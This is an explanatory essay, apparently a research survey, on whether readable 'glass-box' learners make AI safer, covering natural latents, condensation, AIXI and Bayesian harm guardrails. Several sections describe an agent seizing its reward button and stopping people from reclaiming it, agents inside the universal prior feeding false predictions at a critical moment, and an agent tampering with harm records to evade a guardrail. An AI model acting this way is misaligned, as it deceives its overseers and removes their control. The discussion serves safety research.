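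The search might find that some other language describes the world better than Python. It would then have to define that language in Python, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps. A neural network would be a long definition because every parameter would add to the length. A critic replied that Python may be more readable than C, but some Python programs would still be very hard to understand, and not just because of their length. Ruthenis agreed that he was partly assuming the universe can be modeled without such programs.

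The assumption that the shortest description is readable is probably the weakest part of the plan. Demski (2025) points out in *Condensation* that people tend to imagine the shortest program for some data as a beautiful scientific theory, when it could be an incomprehensible mess. Suppose a river's length and a company's tax number happen to share a long string of digits. The shortest description might store the string once and use it for both, although the connection means nothing. Ruthenis expects some such tricks and hopes to discourage them with practical adjustments. But he would then no longer be searching for the shortest description, so he would need a new argument that the result is readable.

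Another critic doubted that people can read even their own world-models, since native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state. The critic guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable version of a future GPT-10's knowledge would be about as useful as GPT-6. Wyeth thought the plan would require something close to a complete solution to program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data.

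Ruthenis has so far offered a plan, but no theorem or working system. He divides the work into three problems. He considers the theory of how to learn an abstraction from examples well developed. He has a clear idea of how to recognise a familiar structure in a new form, but no formal definition. He has barely started on how to divide raw data into suitable examples. He thought three to five years might be enough for the whole project.

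### Natural latents

A learned model would be easier to read if its concepts had to correspond to ours. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which they do. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a hidden variable, called a latent, to explain how the observations are related. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas, for example, the latent might be the temperature. A latent is *natural* if it has two properties:

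- Mediation. To someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy. X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas approximately has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, then any latent of Bob's that has the mediation property determines it. This is because both observations contain the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must account for everything the observations share.

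They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. He could use X₂ for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent on their own, which is the redundancy property.

The results also hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two majorities will usually agree. Given the second batch of tosses, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

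Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. If each batch is a single toss, the bias still explains why the tosses tend to match, but one toss doesn't reveal the bias. Wentworth and Lorell note that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observation alone and accounts for the whole relationship between them.

The theorem has two gaps for someone trying to read a learned model. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but a powerful learner is most useful where it predicts better than people do. It also guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can compute it. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two long stretches of output from the same pseudorandom generator, the seed is a natural latent, because either stretch is enough to identify it and it fully explains both. If Bob stores X₁, his model determines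 the seed, but Alice would have to break the generator to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski explains it using the example of an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

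Suppose a question about fluids needs 50 pages and a question about animal populations needs 60. Both answers use the same 20 pages on differential equations.

| Notebooks | Pages for fluids | Pages for populations | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| One for each question | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Shared mathematics in a third | 50 | 60 | 90 |

Only the last arrangement is best in every column. Ordinary compression ranks arrangements only by their total, so it doesn't favor the third over the first.

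A condensation is *perfect* if answering any set of questions requires reading only as much information as the answers contain, which is the theoretical minimum. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data have matching concepts. More precisely, if we take a concept together with all the more general ones that apply to the same questions, the version in one condensation determines the version in the other. He also proved a weaker result for nearly perfect condensations, where some information may be in neighbouring concepts instead. *Elementary condensation* states informally that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it.

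Condensation helps the builders' case because it describes mathematically how an encyclopedia differs from a compressed file. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski calls the encyclopedia's useful property local relevance, meaning that a typical question needs only a small part of the information. If a learner's knowledge had this property, it could grow a great deal without becoming much harder to consult.

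But the theory counts only the pages fetched. It assumes that clerks can follow any instructions perfectly, and it ignores the effort this takes. A notebook with just the laws of physics would therefore count as an excellent source for a chemistry question, even though no human clerk could work out the answer from it. Perfect condensation also requires a single example to reveal everything about the general concepts behind it, which is rare in real data. The theory gives a way to score an arrangement of notebooks, but builders would still need a fast algorithm to find a good one.

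### A test with context trees

Builders could study how readability changes with size now, without waiting for a very capable learner. They could generate one set of binary data from a source with ten contexts and another from a source with 10,000, then run context tree weighting to a depth of 20 on both. The two learned trees would have the same format, and the builders would know the right answers. People who hadn't seen the data would receive the trees, along with a tool for looking up nodes, and answer questions such as:

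- How likely is a 1 after these 20 digits?
- After which contexts is the next digit almost certain?
- Someone has altered the counts in one branch. Which branch is it?

The first question should be easy with either tree, because it never involves more than 21 nodes. The others test whether people can get an overview. If the effort they take grows in proportion to the number of contexts, each context in a large tree may be clear, but reading them one by one doesn't produce a general understanding. The builders should also train a neural network to the same log loss on the same data and ask similar questions about it, to find out how much the tree format helps.

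A third tree, trained on the Thue–Morse sequence, would test whether a readable model helps people understand what produced the data. At a depth of 20 it would have only about 600 nodes, which a person could read in an afternoon. Of the 60 longest contexts, 56 are always followed by the same digit. But the sequence's simple rule depends on the number of ones in each position's binary form, and a context tree can't represent positions, so the tree doesn't contain the rule. If people who study the tree find the rule no more often than people who study the raw digits, then a model can be small, accurate and readable at every node without helping anyone understand how its data was produced.

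## Whether an understood algorithm is a safer one

People who build glass-box learners usually hope that understanding a powerful system will make it safe. Their argument has four premises, and each could fail even if the others hold:

1. The builders know what the algorithm optimises.
2. They can choose a target that stays harmless when a powerful system pursues it.
3. Their guarantee still holds after the system has learned a great deal and perhaps rewritten parts of itself.
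4. People will use the design.

The best general reason for optimism comes from computer security. Engineers who want a secure program restrict how they write it, because proving an arbitrary program secure afterwards is much harder. For example, if the number of repetitions of every loop must be fixed before the loop starts, a proof of a few lines shows that every program stops, whereas no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Similarly, people who write all their own code know they didn't put a back door in it, but they may never be sure that a program they downloaded has none.

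This is a good argument for building learners from chosen parts. But the engineers know exactly which property they want, and their restrictions cover the whole program. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm, and most of what a capable learner contains comes from data.

A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* thinks designers who understand an algorithm can at least block particular failures, such as Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks an agent for $5 and promises $10¹⁵ in return. If the agent gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected return is $1,000, so it pays. Designers who understand how the agent assigns probabilities can limit those probabilities so that it refuses. But a safe design has to block every failure, and the commenter adds that understanding a system often "just means you know how the AI will kill you".

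### Why AIXI would seize its reward

AIXI fully satisfies the premise about knowing the target. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth could therefore predict from AIXI's definition that it would probably seize control of its reward.

Suppose people reward an agent by pressing a button, and honest work earns it 0.8 per round on average. It could instead spend 20 rounds trying to take over the button, earning nothing during that time. It has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, after which it gets 1 every round, but if it fails, people switch it off. Over N rounds, honest work earns an average of 0.8N and the takeover earns an average of 0.9 × (N − 20), so the takeover earns more if the agent plans more than 180 rounds ahead. This calculation doesn't include what people meant by pressing the button. Once the agent controls the button, it also has a reason to stop people from taking it back.

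Understanding the algorithm lets people see this danger before anyone builds the agent and trace it to explicit planning for future reward, but it doesn't remove the danger. Wyeth notes that ordinary reinforcement learning differs because it uses reward to train a system that later carries out the behaviour it learned. Such a system may or may not pursue reward.

Knowing a learned model's training objective, then, isn't the same as knowing its target. Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence have this problem. But in a comment under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he doubts that a very capable system would drop its trained goal because of, say, a change of date. He asks why a change that could disrupt the system's goal wouldn't also disrupt its skills. The question is reasonable but offers little assurance, since a system could keep its skills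 and use them for something else.

Builders could also give the agent a different target. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible history of the agent's actions and inputs. A history contains nothing else, so if the function assigns a high value to camera images of a tidy room, the agent can score just as well by hanging a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. The builders would want the function to refer to the room itself, which the agent knows only through its world-model.

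### A readable goal in an unreadable model

One proposal is to divide the system into a world-model and a goal. The world-model, which may be enormous and unreadable, predicts what each plan would lead to. The system then scores these predictions against a short, readable goal and carries out the plan with the best score. Legg's theorem suggests that a capable learner's model will be large, but this design keeps the goal small enough to check.

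Wyeth regards pretrained neural networks as close to black-box predictors, which at least output explicit probabilities. But he concedes that reinforcement learning produces behaviour without revealing any plan behind it, so people may have less access to a real system than the proposal assumes.

The main difficulty is that the goal has to be written in the model's own concepts. A model might predict everything people do without any component that represents a person. AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs, so two that predict equally well may have no parts in common, and a goal written for one would be meaningless in the other. Wyeth rules out any plan that depends on finding an object labelled "human values" in an alien set of concepts.

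An approximate match can also fail badly. Suppose the builders find a part of the model that is active whenever a person is present, use it to count the people the system supports, and tell the system to maximise that count. The match is perfect on all their recordings, but the part also responds to mannequins, which never appear in them. If supporting a person costs $20,000 and a mannequin costs $200, the system can score a hundred times higher by spending its budget on mannequins.

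The system could try to learn the goal from people's behaviour, but behaviour alone doesn't determine it. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. In general, a perfect planner with some goal behaves exactly like a planner that has the opposite goal and always picks the option that serves it worst. The two descriptions are about equally long, so a prior that favours short programs doesn't distinguish them.

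A commenter under *Modeling versus Implementation* is more hopeful, arguing that an agent that knew its goal was only an estimate could work to improve it, and that a capable agent could understand any objection people can raise. If it started close enough to the right goal, it might correct the remaining errors. The commenter acknowledges that nobody knows how close is close enough, or whether the agent would do drastic harm first. Wyeth replies that strong optimisation can break any approximate concept, and that he doesn't think learning values would immediately solve this.

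He prefers to aim for a system that limits the damage it does while repeatedly asking people to clarify its goals. Making the system short-sighted might also help. An agent that looked only 100 rounds ahead would leave the reward button alone, because honest work would earn 80 and the takeover 72. But if it found a way to take over in five rounds, the takeover would earn more whenever the agent looked more than 45 rounds ahead. Whether short-sightedness prevents a takeover therefore depends on how capable the agent is, and short-sightedness also rules out useful long-term plans.

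### Agents inside the universal prior

A harmless goal is little protection if the system has the wrong beliefs. An agent that only wants to protect a city might flood it if it became convinced that flooding was the only way to save it. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that some hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior would contain agents that try to produce such beliefs. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument:

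1. A short program can run a whole universe with simple laws, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.
2. If it runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve there and gain control of much of that universe.
3. The program takes its output from some part of the universe, perhaps by reading one cell at regular intervals. The agents work out which parts it is likely to read and take control of them.
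4. The agents realise that people elsewhere may use the Solomonoff prior for important decisions. They simulate those people's world and make the cell print what the people's sensors will record.
5. The predictions are correct, so Bayes' rule gives the program more and more weight.
6. At an important moment, the agents print a false prediction that gets the people to do what the agents want.

Xu guesses that the laws, the starting pattern and the instructions for reading the cell could fit into about 128 bits. An honest program that simulates our universe also has to specify the camera's location, which could take many bits. The agents' program doesn't, because the agents find the camera themselves. They can also ignore people who use an unsuitable reference machine or make unimportant decisions. Xu guesses that a suitable machine is involved in between one in a million and one in a billion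 cases, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases would save the agents 30 to 40 bits.

The mixture bound still limits the number of mistakes, but not how much harm they do. The agents could choose to guess wrong when it would do the most damage. Someone monitoring the log loss would see excellent predictions until then.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because the agents decide to cheat without any instruction in the program to do so. In the discussion under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), a participant objected that the agents would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, using less computing power than it takes to run it. Another participant replied that such differences in computing power are common, because algorithms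 for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

A builder could penalise programs for running time, since the agents' universe has to run for a long time before it predicts anything useful. A common version of this penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so 10³⁰ steps would add only about 100 bits. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that programs that are fast overall can still run slower programs inside them, and that these inner programs could be malign.

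A review under Xu's post argues that the danger could affect any powerful system that prefers simple explanations of its own inputs, not just the Solomonoff prior, because an honest explanation needs extra bits to connect the physical world to those inputs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism would remove this disadvantage if it works as intended. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's theory.

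In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he did before, though he still has many reservations. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and he thinks the agents could exploit this mistake. A sceptical commenter points out that any real system would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.

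The argument relies on too many guesses about unobservable universes to support a confident estimate of the risk, but it gives builders a reason to keep their hypothesis class narrow. A class rich enough to describe people in detail has to include programs that contain agents that make plans, while a context tree is a table of counts and can't contain such an agent.

### Guarantees about behaviour

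If a system rewrites itself, its builders could try to prove that each new version keeps the same goal. If they succeeded, they would know the final version's goal even if they couldn't understand how it worked. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons in such a system therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor acts only on what that system proves. Wyeth thinks this matters less than people once expected, because AI is improving itself more by speeding up software engineering than by rewriting its own code.

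The regret bounds in Kosoy's programme concern only the agent's behaviour, so they can hold even if the learned model is unreadable. But they are only as good as the goal used to measure regret. If the goal is to get people to press a reward button, and seizing the button is the best policy, then low regret over a long enough lifetime requires the agent to seize it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate comes from the Bayesian learner's most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than from an average over its theories.

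To find the plausible theories, one lists them all from the highest current weight to the lowest. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

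The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. That bound is more than α, and the combined weight in the definition can't exceed one, so in that case the true theory always remains plausible.

Suppose a learner has four theories, which started with equal weights:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability that the action causes harm | Largest α at which the theory is plausible |
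|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.33 |
| C | 9% | 40% | 0.09 |
| D | 1% | 90% | 0.01 |

The weighted average probability of harm is 5.7 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0125 (0.05 × 0.25). If the builder chooses 0.012, theories A, B and C are plausible, and the bound is 40 per cent. A guardrail with a 10 per cent limit would block the action, although the average would allow it. Raising α to 0.2 lowers the bound to 2 per cent, but the theorem then guarantees it with a probability of only about 20 per cent.

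This is a partial answer to Christiano's argument. As long as the true theory remains plausible, a deceptive theory can't lower the bound, however much weight it has. It can still raise the bound by predicting that harmless actions will be harmful, which could stop the system from doing anything useful. The problem is worse with a universal prior. If the true theory takes 100 bits to specify, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so even extremely unlikely theories that predict disaster could raise the bound.

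The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has positive weight, and that someone can compute the weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent proposing actions learns to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm, and an agent might tamper with the records the guardrail learns from. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If the records become false, the data favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts recorded harm. But before the first false record, both theories are plausible if α is small enough. If tampering counts as harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail could block the first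 attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, using 1,024 equally likely theories about the arms' rewards. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicted with the agent's safety. They did 10,000 runs for each setting, each lasting at most 25 rounds.

The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but also little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was close to one, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories. A 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005 here, so the guarantee seems to apply only when α is so low that the agent does almost nothing.

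Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 per cent per action. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Builders therefore have to limit the total risk over the system's lifetime as well as the risk of each action.

### Would people use it?

The owners of a guardrail that blocks most useful actions would be tempted to relax it. Persuading developers to replace a language model with a glass-box system would be even harder than persuading them to keep such a guardrail, because no existing glass-box system can do the same work. Developers could agree to use the less capable design for safety's sake, but the agreement would have to include everyone able to build the more dangerous one.

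It might be more realistic to have a glass-box learner check a neural network's actions, since the checker wouldn't need all the network's abilities. But to judge whether an action is harmful, it would still have to model much of what the action does. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights of the theories, which would make part of the learner a black box again.

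If a glass-box learner became competitive, the theory behind it could also make dangerous systems more capable. A commenter under *Glass box learners want to be black box* calls understanding a "strong capability booster", because a system is easier to improve when people know how it works. Another commenter, under the announcement of AIXI Labs, asked how the lab would handle discoveries that made AIXI-like agents more powerful. The lab replied that the concern was "not entirely unfounded", since some would argue that people who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI. It also mentioned a startup, Q Labs, that wants to create AIXI.

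AIXI Labs publishes openly anyway, largely because it thinks powerful AI will probably arrive before its theories could speed up AI development. It adds that engineers usually achieve new capabilities before anyone can explain them, and that only useless alignment research is completely free of the risk of speeding up development. These are better arguments for explaining existing systems than for inventing a new learning algorithm, because a successful glass-box learner would be a new capability.

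Wyeth expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant and, he hopes, much safer algorithms, because people could remove unnecessary complications and choose the target wisely. If so, progress that depends on understanding may be better than equally fast progress by trial and error. But this benefit depends on what people understand. A theory of prediction that helps builders make a stronger learner, but not specify a harmless goal, would increase the danger. Wyeth also warns that writing the shortest possible program for general intelligence isn't inherently useful for safety.
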